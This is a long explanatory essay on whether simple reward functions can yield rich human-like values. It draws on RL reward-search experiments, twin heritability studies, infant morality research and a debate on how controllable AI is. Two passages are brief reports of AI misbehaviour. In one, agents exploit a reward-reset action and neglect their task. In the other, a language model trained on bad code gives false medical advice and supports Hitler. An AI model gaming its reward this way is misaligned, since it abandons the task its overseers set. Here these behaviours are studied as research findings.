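Both searched reward functions did better than the task reward or a novelty bonus on all three tasks. Metoyer had published the plan before starting the search, so these comparisons were probably not chosen to flatter the results. But only 4 of the 20 agents with the CMA-ES reward fully learned the new task, while all 20 with the hand-designed reward did. On that task, the hand-designed reward still rewarded exploring, but it rewarded picking up an object only if it was a key and opening a door only if it was the locked one. Someone who knew which events mattered could therefore do better than the search, though the hand-designed reward did badly on UnlockPickup, where it used general events.

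Random search did about as well as CMA-ES on the two tasks used in the search. Metoyer suggests that only four yes-or-no choices mattered much, such as whether picking things up is good. If so, one random candidate in 16 would get all four right, and 120 candidates would include several good ones. Metoyer proposed this explanation after seeing the results and hasn't tested it, but it shows how a search can be easy when many answers are acceptable.

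The scores could also be misleading. The three best CMA-ES candidates scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower when Metoyer tested them again, as you would expect if the search had favoured candidates that scored well by luck. But the best random candidates scored higher on their second test, so luck may not be the whole explanation.

Metoyer then gave agents an action that was not available during the search. The action reset all four needs to zero without penalty, which counted as relief and so earned a reward. New agents trained on DoorKey with this action and the CMA-ES reward had an average success rate of 0.14, compared with 0.83 for agents without the action. The agents with the action also did worse than agents that had only the task reward.

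Late in training, the agents used the reset on 8 per cent of steps, less often than if they had chosen actions at random, so they weren't fixated on it. More likely, the reset gave them nearly all the reward their needs could provide, leaving little to draw them towards keys and doors. The search couldn't have favoured a reward function that worked despite the reset, because no candidate had been tested with it.

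### Schedules and programs

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) used four evolutionary algorithms to search for good schedules of rewards that change during training, much as some human drives change with age. Fifteen numbers set how much the agent valued three things at different stages: having an effect on the world, seeing new things and getting closer to the goal.

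On an easier key-and-door task, the task reward alone scored 0.668. All four schedules did at least slightly better, and the best scored 0.744. On a harder task, the task reward alone scored 0.871. One schedule reached 0.902, another fell to 0.755, and the other two scored 0.266 because agents failed completely in seven of ten training runs. The search had tested each schedule in a single run, with the same random starting conditions for all of them, so it may have picked schedules that merely suited those conditions.

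The schedules also put novelty first on both tasks, whereas Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's account of human development puts the pleasure of having an effect before the pleasure of novelty. The best order for an agent in a grid may differ from the best order for a baby.

Language models now make it possible to search through reward functions written as programs. Random edits to a program usually break it, but a language model can generate sensible ones. *R²E* (2026), for example, uses a language model to combine the two best reward functions found so far and make controlled changes to the result.

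*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), from Google DeepMind, evolves reward programs without setting a task. The system trains one agent on each program, then tests every agent on every program. A program survives if its own agent does better on it than any other agent, and better than random behaviour. One language model analyses the results and selects what kind of goal to try next, and another writes the new program.

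After three runs in each of four environments, the agents' behaviour was 1.8 times as diverse as it was without the planning model. The researchers then gave a controller 15 of the evolved agents from a card game and trained it to choose among them for ten new objectives. After 10,000 practice games, the controller did better than agents trained from scratch for 20,000 games.

Bolouri and colleagues found reusable skills without specifying in advance what they were for. But their test for survival favours goals that are learnable and different from one another, whether or not anyone would want an agent to have them. To find compassion or fairness this way, researchers would need a test that detects them. The search also starts with a language model that has learned a great deal from people, an advantage that evolution didn't have.

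### Copying a reward that evolution found

Someone who could read the human reward function from the brain wouldn't need to repeat evolution's search, and might have only a few hundred kilobytes to write down. But the copied numbers might not suit a different learner. The thirst penalty of 0.04 worked for an animal with a particular way of learning, lifespan and grid. An AI that learned faster or lived longer might need less help from its rewards, or might find ways to satisfy them that no human ever had.

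Some rewards do transfer. Metoyer describes work by Zheng and colleagues in which rewards learned over many simulated lifetimes also helped other kinds of agents and still worked when the environment behaved differently. If human drives are that robust, an engineer could start from them and adjust only a few settings, a far smaller search than evolution's. If they are as delicate as the thirst penalty, the engineer would have to retune many of them together and would need some way to tell when the result was right. Evolution selected drives by how many descendants they produced, but an engineer couldn't use that measure to check whether an AI had acquired human values.

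## Do simple rewards lead to rich values?

An engineer who copied the human reward function into an AI would be relying on simple rewards to produce rich values. A viewer commenting on *The Big Picture of Alignment Talk Part 1* asked how human values can be as complicated as many AI safety researchers believe if genes supply only tens or hundreds of things about as complex as a fuzzy face detector. They could be that complicated because genes aren't the only source of information in an adult brain.

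### Adding up the information

Write K(x) for the description length of x. Let V be an adult's values, R the reward function, L the learner (the brain's starting state, learning rules and timetable) and E everything the person has experienced. Then:

K(V) ≤ K(R) + K(L) + K(E) + c

This holds because we can describe someone's values by describing the rewards, the learner and the experience, then adding an instruction to run the learner through the experience and report what it ends up valuing. The constant c is the length of that instruction, which is the same for everyone. E has to include chance events inside the brain, since these also affect how the brain develops.

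The constrained part of the genome, which supplies most of R and L, holds about 75 megabytes, and experience can supply much more. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 420 million seconds by the age of 20. If the brain took in only 100 useful bits a second, a low figure for eyes and ears, the total would be 5 gigabytes, or 70 times the constrained DNA. Even a billion lines, the top of Byrnes's guess about adult desires, would need less than 1,000 bits a second. A short reward function therefore doesn't tightly limit how complex a person's values can be.

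The inequality gives only a maximum, though. A thermostat could be exposed to 20 years of complicated weather and still only hold the room at 20 degrees. Experience makes values richer only if the learner retains a lot of it and some of what is retained affects what the learner wants.

Imagine identical twins adopted at birth by different families. One grows up where men take off their hats in a place of worship, and the other where men cover their heads. As adults, each feels uncomfortable doing what the other considers respectful. Their genes are the same, so the difference must come from experience or chance. Real societies differ at least this much. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2024) notes that the clothes societies require or forbid range from penis sheaths to powdered wigs, and cites evidence that by age nine, children in different cultures have different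 norms of fairness.

But perhaps the twins have the same value after all. Both want approval, and each has learned how to get it locally.

### Means and ends

The chess program AlphaZero shows why this objection matters. Its reward is simply for winning, but it may give up a piece for a better position, and a commentator might say that it values control of the centre. If programmers swapped the rewards for winning and losing and trained it further, it would learn to lose, and would keep control of the centre only if that helped. Its strategy would take far longer to describe than its goal, which fits on one line. Human honesty and love of art might likewise be parts of an elaborate strategy for getting a few innate rewards.

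A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because cheats lose customers treats honesty as a means. Another shopkeeper learned honesty from her parents' praise and now gives the right change without thinking about what she gains. Honesty is an end in her decisions, even though rewards taught it to her and may still sustain it. A person's aim can therefore differ from what keeps that aim in place, while for AlphaZero both are winning.

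Most of the evidence concerns the aim. In 2006, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich argued that people follow norms "as ultimate ends". Heyes summarises their case and the experiments that others have used to support it. People tip in restaurants they will never visit again. In anonymous, single-round games, players give away more money than they have to. Players also pay to punish someone who hasn't contributed to a common fund, and some punish unfairness they have only watched.

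These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people always calculate their own gain, but they don't show that norms survive without innate rewards. On Byrnes's theory, just imagining how a stingy tip would look can be unpleasant, even when nobody will find out. Players may also bring habits into the laboratory from ordinary life, where they usually do meet the same people again.

A better test would change the reward and watch what happens, as Robinson and Berridge did when they depleted rats of salt. Suppose a drug or a brain injury stopped someone from enjoying approval. If the person immediately began to lie whenever lying was useful, honesty had been a means of getting approval. If honesty faded over several years, approval had been sustaining it. If honesty never faded, it might have become independent of approval, or other rewards might have taken over, as may happen with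 concern for others in people born blind.

Honesty might also have become just a habit. Millidge points out that people often keep old habits of thought after abandoning the values behind them. One way to tell a habit from a value would be to put the person in an unfamiliar situation, such as writing a job reference. Someone who wants to be honest will work out what honesty requires there, but a habit of giving the right change won't help.

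A thought experiment can separate the two questions for art. A painter is offered a pill that produces the satisfaction of having finished a good picture. If she refuses because she wants the picture to exist, she isn't aiming at satisfaction. But her refusal wouldn't show that she would keep painting all her life if it never satisfied her.

### Agents with simple drives

Researchers can choose an artificial agent's rewards, which they can't do with a child, and see what else develops. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave agents a single bodily need, to keep their energy near a target level. In the simplest version, one agent controls the food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has no other source. Passing the food never improves the giver's energy.

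Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of giver. The first was aware only of its own energy. The second could also see its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. The third counted half of its partner's need as its own, which they call affective empathy. The fourth had both kinds of empathy. Only the third and fourth learned to share food reliably, and the fourth did so more selectively, when its partner was short of energy.

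A selfish agent gained nothing by sharing in that world, so the result isn't surprising. A more informative result is that sharing also failed to appear in a two-dimensional world where it could have benefited a selfish agent. Both agents could move and collect food, but each had an accident about once every 2,000 steps and couldn't move again until the other fed it. Agents whose reward depended only on their own energy still didn't learn to help, even when they could see that their partner needed food.

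Yoshida and Man then stopped giving the agent direct access to its partner's energy. Instead, each agent displayed a crude facial expression, made of five numbers that depended on its energy. The giver learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then used what it had learned to read its partner's expression. This resembles Byrnes's proposal that Ben understands Zoe's stress using predictors trained on his own. In a small grid world, agents that only recognised their partner's need kept the pair alive for about 350 steps. Agents that shared the need kept the pair alive for about 2,100 steps, and agents that did both for 2,600 to 2,800.

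In these experiments, the researchers added concern for the partner to the reward function as one short term. The agents learned how to act on that concern, but they did not develop it from hunger.

Curiosity isn't enough to make agents sociable either, according to *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025). Two agents move around a circle, and each feels a buzz when it crosses the other agent, a fixed object or the other agent's "shadow", which follows that agent at a fixed distance but feels nothing. People who play this game spend most of their time with each other, but agents rewarded for finding surprises in seemingly predictable places showed no overall preference for company. An agent's predictions are always imperfect somewhere, so even a fixed object can keep surprising it.

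The agents sought each other out when they were rewarded for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing and being influenced. Neither reward required a detector for faces or people, since an object that never responds can't provide much of either. This somewhat supports Cannell's view that a general drive for control could produce social motives. But the programmers had specified which buzzes the agents should count as their own doing, and an infant would have to learn or inherit this.

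Fernando and colleagues also tested whether these rewards could help agents cooperate. One agent received a private signal and earned points when the other was in the correct half of the circle. The second agent earned nothing for being there. With the reward for mutual influence, the first agent learned to guide the second by interacting with it in ways that rewarded it. Without the mutual-influence reward, the second agent didn't cooperate. But the agents had learned to deal with one particular partner, and the researchers don't expect the skill to transfer to others.

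*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) also found that social behaviour needed a social reward, in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Agents rewarded only for the task coordinated poorly. Agents also rewarded for being predictable, aligning their values with the other player's and taking account of who had the advantage did much better, and their behaviour resembled successful human coordination. The researchers took these three principles from norms that humans had already developed.

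Agents with simple drives still fall behind people in a richer world. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play Crafter, a game like Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without telling them its aims. They also trained AI agents for a million steps with curiosity rewards, given either for visiting varied situations or for gaining new information. Adults did better than these agents on all five measures of exploration. Agents with a reward designed for the game beat the curious agents on most measures and matched adults on one.

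The comparison isn't entirely fair, because adults know what an axe is for before they start. In the same study, people who did well tended to visit varied situations and to gain more control over what happened next, while gaining information for its own sake didn't correlate with success. Children whose self-talk was more often about goals, such as "I need meat!", tended to explore better. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that language may help children form goals as well as describe them.

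None of these agents developed anything like honesty or a taste for art. That is weak evidence against simple rewards, because the inequality applies to agents too. The first food-sharing world has only four possible states, since each of the two agents has either high or low energy. An agent can't acquire rich values there, however long it stays, because there is almost nothing in its world to have values about.

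### What culture supplies

Fernando and colleagues ask whether newborns kept alive on a desert island by unfeeling robots, without ever meeting an adult, would develop a language. The same question applies to values. The children would have the usual human drives, but nobody would tell them stories, teach them a religion or object when they lied. Deaf children without a sign language invent one together, but this isn't a clean test because they grow up among people who talk.

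In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes argues that genes provide only a "starter kit", much like a chimpanzee's with a few adjustments. People are less aggressive towards each other than their primate ancestors were and find social contact more rewarding. They also have a greater general capacity for learning and self-control. Babies attend to faces and voices from birth, and especially enjoy events that respond to their own actions, much as the agents on the circle did. Heyes calls these changes "Small Ordinary", and thinks they let children acquire from the people around them "Big Special" abilities such as language, imitation, understanding other minds and morality.

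Gaze following shows how simple rewards could lead to rich values. A baby that likes faces will often look at eyes. When the eyes move, they often point at something interesting, so ordinary learning from reward can teach the baby to look there too. The baby then learns about whatever adults consider worth looking at.

Reading is Heyes's clearest case of culture building a new mental ability. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for us to have evolved genes for reading, yet people who learn to read develop specialised machinery for it in the brain. Morality is harder to explain this way. Every known society has norms, whereas many had no writing, and three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something the wrong way. Both facts fit the earlier view that people have machinery dedicated to norms. Heyes instead thinks people inherit general learning processes and build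 the rest through conversation and reasoning with others. If societies can't hold together without norms, norms could be universal without specialised genes, so we can't decide between the two views from universality alone.

If Heyes is right, much of the information in a person's values comes from a part of E that earlier generations have already filtered, keeping practices that spread well and dropping others. A child doesn't have to work out from a few rewards that promises matter, because thousands of people have already turned the idea into words, stories and punishments. Simple rewards may produce rich values only in a child who grows up among people who already have such values.

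Millidge describes how such ideas could come to motivate people. Once people have enough food and safety, their basic rewards give them little guidance about what to do next. They rely instead on what their world model predicts a person should do, and much of that prediction comes from language. People talk about fairness and loyalty so often that a child learning to predict speech develops clear concepts of both. Parents praise the child for behaving fairly, and words such as "good" and "right" already have pleasant associations, so the new concepts become attractive too. The cortex also sends signals to the dopamine system, which may allow a concept to act as a reward itself.

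On this account, approval can spread between ideas that merely occur together. If people who share one of your political opinions keep expressing a second opinion, it may start to feel right to you even if the two have no logical connection. Someone could therefore come to value something that never brought them any reward. This is one way a value can become an end in itself, since the person never learned it as a way to get anything.

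Byrnes's example of sociopaths is a problem for a purely linguistic account of values. Sociopaths hear and understand the same talk about fairness as everyone else, but apparently don't care about it. But Millidge thinks innate rewards help connect concepts to behaviour, so sociopaths may have different innate rewards. If so, culture supplies most of the content of people's values, but a few innate rewards determine whether people care about it.

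### Are values with few dimensions easy to learn?

Rich values might still have a simple structure that an outsider could learn. Gunnar Zarncke argues in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* that evolution shaped human motivation through a few narrow channels, something like the signals in Byrnes's steering subsystem, and that an AI could learn human values from behaviour only because of this. Zarncke is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

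The numbers come from a theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function by watching someone act. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example. A driver weighs up several features of a situation, such as the distance to the next car and to any pedestrians. The program knows the features but not how much weight the driver gives each one. It will probably learn to drive nearly as well, by the driver's own standards, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies:

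m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k / δ)

Here k is the number of features, ε is how far the program's total reward may fall short of the driver's, and δ is the chance of failure. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and a γ of 0.99 means looking about 100 steps ahead. Zarncke sets ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05. With γ at 0.99, the formula gives about 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and about 21 billion for 1,000. Zarncke concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless, but that reducing the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about 200 might make the problem solvable.

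But the theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, and fewer may do. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a similar guarantee with a much lower requirement:

m ≥ [2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k / δ)

If there are no other sources of error, ε′ is a third of ε. The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm. Abbeel and Ng required the combined error across all features to be small, which gets harder with every feature added. Since the weights can't add up to more than 1, it is enough to estimate each feature accurately. Syed and Schapire believe their lower figure applies to Abbeel and Ng's method too.

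Zarncke also describes an ε of 0.1 as a 10 per cent tolerance, but ε is an amount of total reward. When γ is 0.99, the total can reach 100, so an ε of 0.1 is a tolerance of 0.1 per cent. The table shows how much these two points matter.

| Allowed shortfall, with γ = 0.99 | Formula | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the maximum | Abbeel and Ng | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
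| 0.1% of the maximum | Syed and Schapire | 110 million | 190 million | 1.8 |
| 10% of the maximum | Abbeel and Ng | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| 10% of the maximum | Syed and Schapire | 11,000 | 19,000 | 1.8 |

With the better formula and a true 10 per cent tolerance, 1,000 features need 19,000 demonstrations instead of 21 billion. So having many dimensions wouldn't by itself make values impossible to learn from behaviour.

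The harder problem is that both theorems assume the program already has the features. If one feature is whether an action is kind, the program has to learn only one number, the weight on kindness. But it needs a way to detect kindness before it can start, and that could require a much longer description than the weight does.

One of Zarncke's readers cited experiments in which training a language model to write bad code also makes it give false medical advice and support Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's internal activity often control the whole change, so the reader thought that a model's understanding of morality might take up very little space. Another reader replied that models probably have a single direction for elephants too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already contains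 the concept.

The first reader accepted this and suggested an upper limit of 8 gigabytes for a description of goodness. Some models that size have a decent grasp of goodness, along with everything else they encode. That limit is still about a hundred times the size of the constrained human genome, so it can't show that goodness is simple enough for genes to describe. Evidence from other AI systems doesn't show this either. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (Todorov and Sabatelli, 2026) points to growing evidence that what an agent needs to know about value in a task has few dimensions, but the paper is about the agent's task, not human values.

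Another reader doubted that the genome has much to do with how simple human values are. Any effective learner needs a preference for simple solutions, so human values might be fairly simple even if the genome were enormous. The reader also pointed out that detailed experience can produce complicated values from a simple reward function, which is the point of the inequality above.

Zarncke proposes testing whether values have about ten dimensions by asking people to choose between pairs of options and predicting their later choices. If so, predictions should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that. Such a result would suggest that about ten features explain most of people's choices, but each feature could still be very hard to describe.

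## Do heritability and infant behaviour point to more detailed inheritance?

Predicting people's choices might reveal how many features they care about, but not whether those features came from their genes. Twin studies give some evidence on that, and Geoffrey Miller relied on them in his 2022 critique of shard theory.

Miller considers shard theory close to a blank-slate view, though he accepts that no credible theory makes the slate completely blank, since even the strictest behaviourists agreed that sugar is innately rewarding. He thinks shard theory gives genes too small a role to explain two findings. First, differences in people's values, including political, religious and moral ones, are heritable. Miller cites a 2015 review covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 49 per cent. Second, the heritability of many traits rises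 with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller argues that heritability should fall with age if genes set up a few crude rewards before birth and upbringing determined the rest.

### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the differences between people, in a particular population, that comes from differences in their genes. Suppose researchers ask many pairs of adult twins how much they value tradition. The answers of identical twins correlate at 0.50, and those of fraternal twins at 0.30. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds grow up in the same home. In the simplest model:

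- Identical twins: genes + home = 0.50
- Fraternal twins: half of genes + home = 0.30

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.20 for half the effect of genes, so the whole effect is 0.40 and heritability is 40 per cent. The shared home accounts for another 10 per cent. The remaining 50 per cent comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including luck and careless answers to the questionnaire.

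This calculation assumes that parents don't treat identical twins more alike just because they are identical, and that each gene's effect is the same whatever a person's other genes or upbringing. The results can also vary widely with the method. According to *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, the heritability of behavioural problems is 58 per cent in twin studies but 6 per cent in studies that add up the effects of measured genetic variants. In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes argues that for personality the two methods differ mainly because genes act in combination, which the second method misses.

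Even a perfect estimate of heritability wouldn't measure how much detail genes supply. Byrnes points out that the number of arms a person has depends heavily on genes but has low heritability, because most people with fewer than two arms lost one in an accident. Similarly, if everyone inherited the same very detailed sense of fairness, its heritability would be zero. Divorce is heritable, even though genes don't describe marriage law.

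### How a few settings could make many values heritable

Suppose one inherited number, with 16 possible levels, sets how rewarding a person finds novelty. People with a high level tend to like spicy food, foreign travel and experimental music, and perhaps looser immigration rules. A twin study would find all four preferences heritable, even though the genes supplied only 4 bits of information, none of it about music or immigration.

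This is essentially Byrnes's reply to Miller. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he says he firmly believes both that genes strongly affect adult personality and that people learn their goals and preferences within their lifetimes. People inherit slightly different reward functions, so different ways of living satisfy them. Cannell adds that people may also inherit different settings for curiosity or for how long each part of the brain stays easy to change.

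Turner makes a similar point about mathematics. Mathematical ability appears to be heritable, but our ancestors weren't selected for doing algebra, so genes probably affect this ability through general features of how the brain learns. Genes can also affect behaviour through the body. One of Miller's readers suggested that playing basketball is heritable mostly because height is. Similarly, someone born small and weak might learn to fear aggressive people because such people are more dangerous to them.

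Byrnes also expects heritability to rise with age. A child whose reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't become an authoritarian before encountering those ideas. As people move, change jobs and make new friends, they get more chances to find the ideas and habits that suit them. Their rewards can also change, as they do at puberty. But Byrnes doesn't know what kind of reward function would make authoritarianism appealing, so the example is missing its most important step.

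Twin and adoption studies often find that growing up in the same home has little effect on adult personality. Byrnes attributes this to parents controlling few of a child's rewards. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get that reward 3,000 times a day, at exactly the right moment, while parents offer praise a few times a day and often for the wrong thing. This explanation counts against accounts such as Millidge's, in which parental praise teaches children to value fairness. But most parents within a culture praise similar things, so their praise could affect every child without making children differ. For the same reason, most twin studies would not detect the effect of culture on the twins described earlier, who grew up with opposite rules about hats.

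### Political and moral values in twins

Researchers have studied conservatism more than most values, usually by asking people their views on a list of social issues. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reviews the results. In a study of 30,000 twins and relatives in Virginia, Eaves and colleagues estimated heritability at 65 per cent for men and 45 per cent for women. Bouchard and colleagues found 56 per cent in twins who had grown up apart, so a shared home can't fully explain the resemblance. Another study by Eaves and colleagues, of people aged 9 to 75, found signs of genetic influence only after about age 20. *Great minds think different* suggests that young adults who leave home can choose surroundings that suit their inherited dispositions, which is close to Byrnes's explanation.

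Some measures of moral attitudes show similar heritability. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes research by Timothy Bates in which 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia answered questions about two parts of utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Impartial concern for everyone's well-being was 58 per cent heritable, and willingness to harm some people for a greater good was 42 per cent heritable.

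These findings refute the idea that upbringing alone makes people's values differ, but not shard theory, whose supporters never predicted low heritability. Pope's own rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in any given trait, including values.

### Telling settings from content

If genes mainly set the strength of general drives, values that depend on the same drive should tend to be inherited together, whereas genes that specify values in detail should be able to change one value without changing related values. The evidence is mixed. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* reports that attitudes to authority and inequality share genetic influences with trust and altruism, as expected if they share some drives. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* reports that genes explain up to almost half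 the variation in political participation, and suggests that an inherited motive to join with others may be partly responsible.

However, *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports that even the larger correlations between the main personality traits and political attitudes are usually only 0.2 to 0.3. Squaring these shows that one trait explains 4 to 9 per cent of the variation in attitudes, so political attitudes can't be a simple by-product of the traits psychologists usually measure. But personality questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves, which may be a poor measure of the strength of a drive in the hypothalamus.

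Changes in opinion over time are clearer evidence against detailed inheritance. Americans went from mostly opposing gay marriage to mostly supporting it within a few decades, far too fast for genes to have changed much. People's positions on such issues can be heritable both before and after a shift like this, but their genes can't specify the position itself. Genes might instead affect how readily someone accepts a new norm, or how much they dislike disorder.

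Miller's strongest examples of detailed inheritance come from other animals. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, and prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads. Miller says these adaptations encode a fear of death, in the sense that they reliably help an animal avoid dying. Turner agrees that evolution produces such adaptations all the time, but his claim is about a circuit that detects the thought of death. He imagines frogs that learn to recognise a dangerous undercurrent that has no particular look, sound or feel. Evolution might be unable to give frogs an innate fear of it, and biologists wouldn't notice the failure, because they study the adaptations that did evolve. If people reacted to something their senses can't directly detect, and had no chance to learn that reaction, this would be much better evidence for Miller's view than another example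 of an animal avoiding predators.

### When one gene changes a drive

Rare genetic conditions show more directly how a single gene can affect motivation. The *MC4R* gene makes a receptor that helps neurons in the hypothalamus detect when the body has enough energy. People with one faulty copy are often extremely hungry from early childhood, and faults in this gene are the most common known single-gene cause of severe obesity.

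The fault also affects which foods people choose. In 2016 van der Klaauw and colleagues offered people three versions of a chicken korma that looked and tasted alike but differed in fat content. People with faulty *MC4R* genes ate almost twice as much of the fattiest version as lean people did, but less of a sugary dessert. So the fault doesn't simply increase appetite for all foods. But the gene doesn't specify particular dishes, and Byrnes notes that obesity genes in general make people obese only where there is plenty to eat.

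Williams syndrome, in which about 26 genes are missing from one copy of chromosome 7, affects social motives. Most people with the syndrome have some intellectual disability, and many are strikingly friendly, approach strangers without hesitation and look intently at faces. They also tend to be anxious about other things and often find it hard to keep friends, so the syndrome increases their interest in approaching people but not their social skill.

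A change like this may also affect learned attitudes. In 2010 Santos and colleagues found that 20 children with Williams syndrome showed no sign of the racial stereotypes other children held, though they had the usual stereotypes about boys and girls. The researchers thought that racial stereotypes might depend on social fear, which is unusually low in people with the syndrome. The study was small, but its explanation fits Byrnes's view well, because the children would be missing a reaction rather than an inherited opinion about race.

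Both conditions look like changes to the settings of a drive, but that doesn't show that the drive is simple. Pulling one wire out of a radio can make it hum, but the radio needs many other parts to play music. *MC4R* is one part of a system that involves many kinds of cell. To support the idea that people inherit detailed content, geneticists would need to find something more selective, such as a mutation that removes people's dislike of cheating but leaves their friendliness, fear and wish for approval intact.

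### Do babies prefer helpers?

If genes specified moral values in detail, some of those values might appear before children could have learned them. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported an apparent example. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. A second shape sometimes pushed the climber up, and a third sometimes pushed it back down. When an experimenter offered the babies the second and third shapes, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the one that had helped.

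In another version, the object on the hill had no eyes and never moved by itself, and the babies showed no preference between the shapes that pushed it. Other babies chose between a neutral bystander and either a helper or a hinderer. At each age, seven of eight preferred the helper to the bystander, and seven of eight preferred the bystander to the hinderer. This suggested that babies both like helpers and dislike hinderers.

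In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced at the top of the hill, so babies might have liked the helper because it appeared just before something fun. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, babies preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version didn't point steadily uphill, so babies may not have understood what it was trying to do.

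*Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, a much larger study with Hamlin as senior author, later tested the preference again. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies and included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis. Of the 379 who saw a climber with eyes, 187 (49.34 per cent) preferred the helper. Of the 188 who saw an object without eyes, 105 preferred the shape that pushed it up. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

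With 379 babies, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. The result is consistent with a slight preference, but not with one nearly as strong as the 26 out of 28 in the original experiment. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later or doesn't exist.

They also replaced the live puppets with videos so that every laboratory would present the same show, and PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* suggests that this may have affected how babies engaged with the characters. Michael Frank, who founded the group of laboratories behind the study, warns in the article against assuming that the original finding was wrong. This is reasonable, but a preference that disappears on a screen would be less robust than many people had supposed. More than two-fifths of the babies also dropped out of the analysis, so the result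 may not apply to babies who fuss or refuse to choose.

Even a strong preference for helpers would have been limited evidence that infants inherit detailed moral content. A six-month-old has spent months with people who help, so the preference could be learned. It could also depend on a cue as simple as upward movement or a bounce. The absence of the preference at six months doesn't show that it isn't inherited either, because some inherited drives begin years later.

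### An inherited first draft

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, takes a middle position. According to *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, it holds that everyone inherits five foundations, concerning care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that culture and upbringing affect how far each develops. Haidt borrows Gary Marcus's comparison, in which genes write the first draft of the mind and experience revises it.

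In 2011 Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland objected that moral foundations theory had too little biological support. They argued that claims about innate mental modules should fit what is known about genes and brain development. Most genes affect many traits and most brain areas take part in many tasks, so it is doubtful that each foundation has its own inherited module. They added that people everywhere might value fairness because all societies face similar problems and find similar solutions.

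Haidt and Craig Joseph replied that this standard would exclude almost every claim about innate psychology, since scientists can rarely trace even strongly heritable traits to particular genes. They also said they didn't mean fixed, separate modules, and that much of what is innate could be a readiness to learn, which builds more specialised abilities during childhood. The first point is fair, but the second makes the theory much less distinctive. A foundation of this kind would resemble the monkeys' readiness to fear snakes, and could be compatible with Byrnes's account.

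Twin studies haven't given the theory much support either. Kevin Smith and colleagues reported in 2016 that Australian twins' scores on the five foundations were neither heritable nor stable over time. A reply on Haidt's website, The Righteous Mind, argues that their first questionnaire was too short and too poor to show much. Smith and Peter Hatemi returned to the question with moral dilemmas in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*. A reanalysis of the earlier data used methods chosen to inflate heritability, but the estimates still didn't exceed 24 per cent, even with the better questionnaire. Models with no genetic influence fitted just as well.

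This is a problem for the claim that people differ in their moral foundations because of their genes. But it is weak evidence about whether everyone shares the same first draft, because a trait that everyone inherits can have zero heritability. A better test would be to look for crude signals that each foundation could start from. Care might begin with the sound of crying, and sanctity with the smell of rotten food, but it is harder to think of a sight, sound or smell that would reliably indicate loyalty or fairness.

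## What follows for giving an AI human-like values?

Genes could build a value such as loyalty only from something the senses can detect, but someone training a language model can type the word "loyalty". AI developers also have other advantages over evolution and parents. AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that these advantages should make an AI's values easier to shape than a child's. Byrnes quotes their argument at length and rejects much of it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

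Belrose and Pope argue that if parents' crude methods can instil values in children, developers' better methods should work on AI. Parents can't see inside or edit a child's brain. They provide role models, and they use rewards and punishments that work through the child's innate drives. These methods often misfire, and some children rebel by doing the opposite of what they're told, but most people absorb the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. Developers can read every number in an artificial network and calculate how to change each one to make a desired behaviour more likely. They also control everything the AI sees in training, and they can reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent.

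Byrnes thinks children grow up kind mainly because innate drives make them want to fit in and be liked. He finds crediting parents for this almost as absurd as crediting them for a child's four-chambered heart. If he is right, ordinary upbringing works because children have drives that make them respond to it, and a learner with different drives might not. The twin studies described earlier support him only in part, because they can't detect the effect of values that nearly every family teaches. Better evidence comes from one of his readers, who points out that some sociopaths had a normal upbringing.

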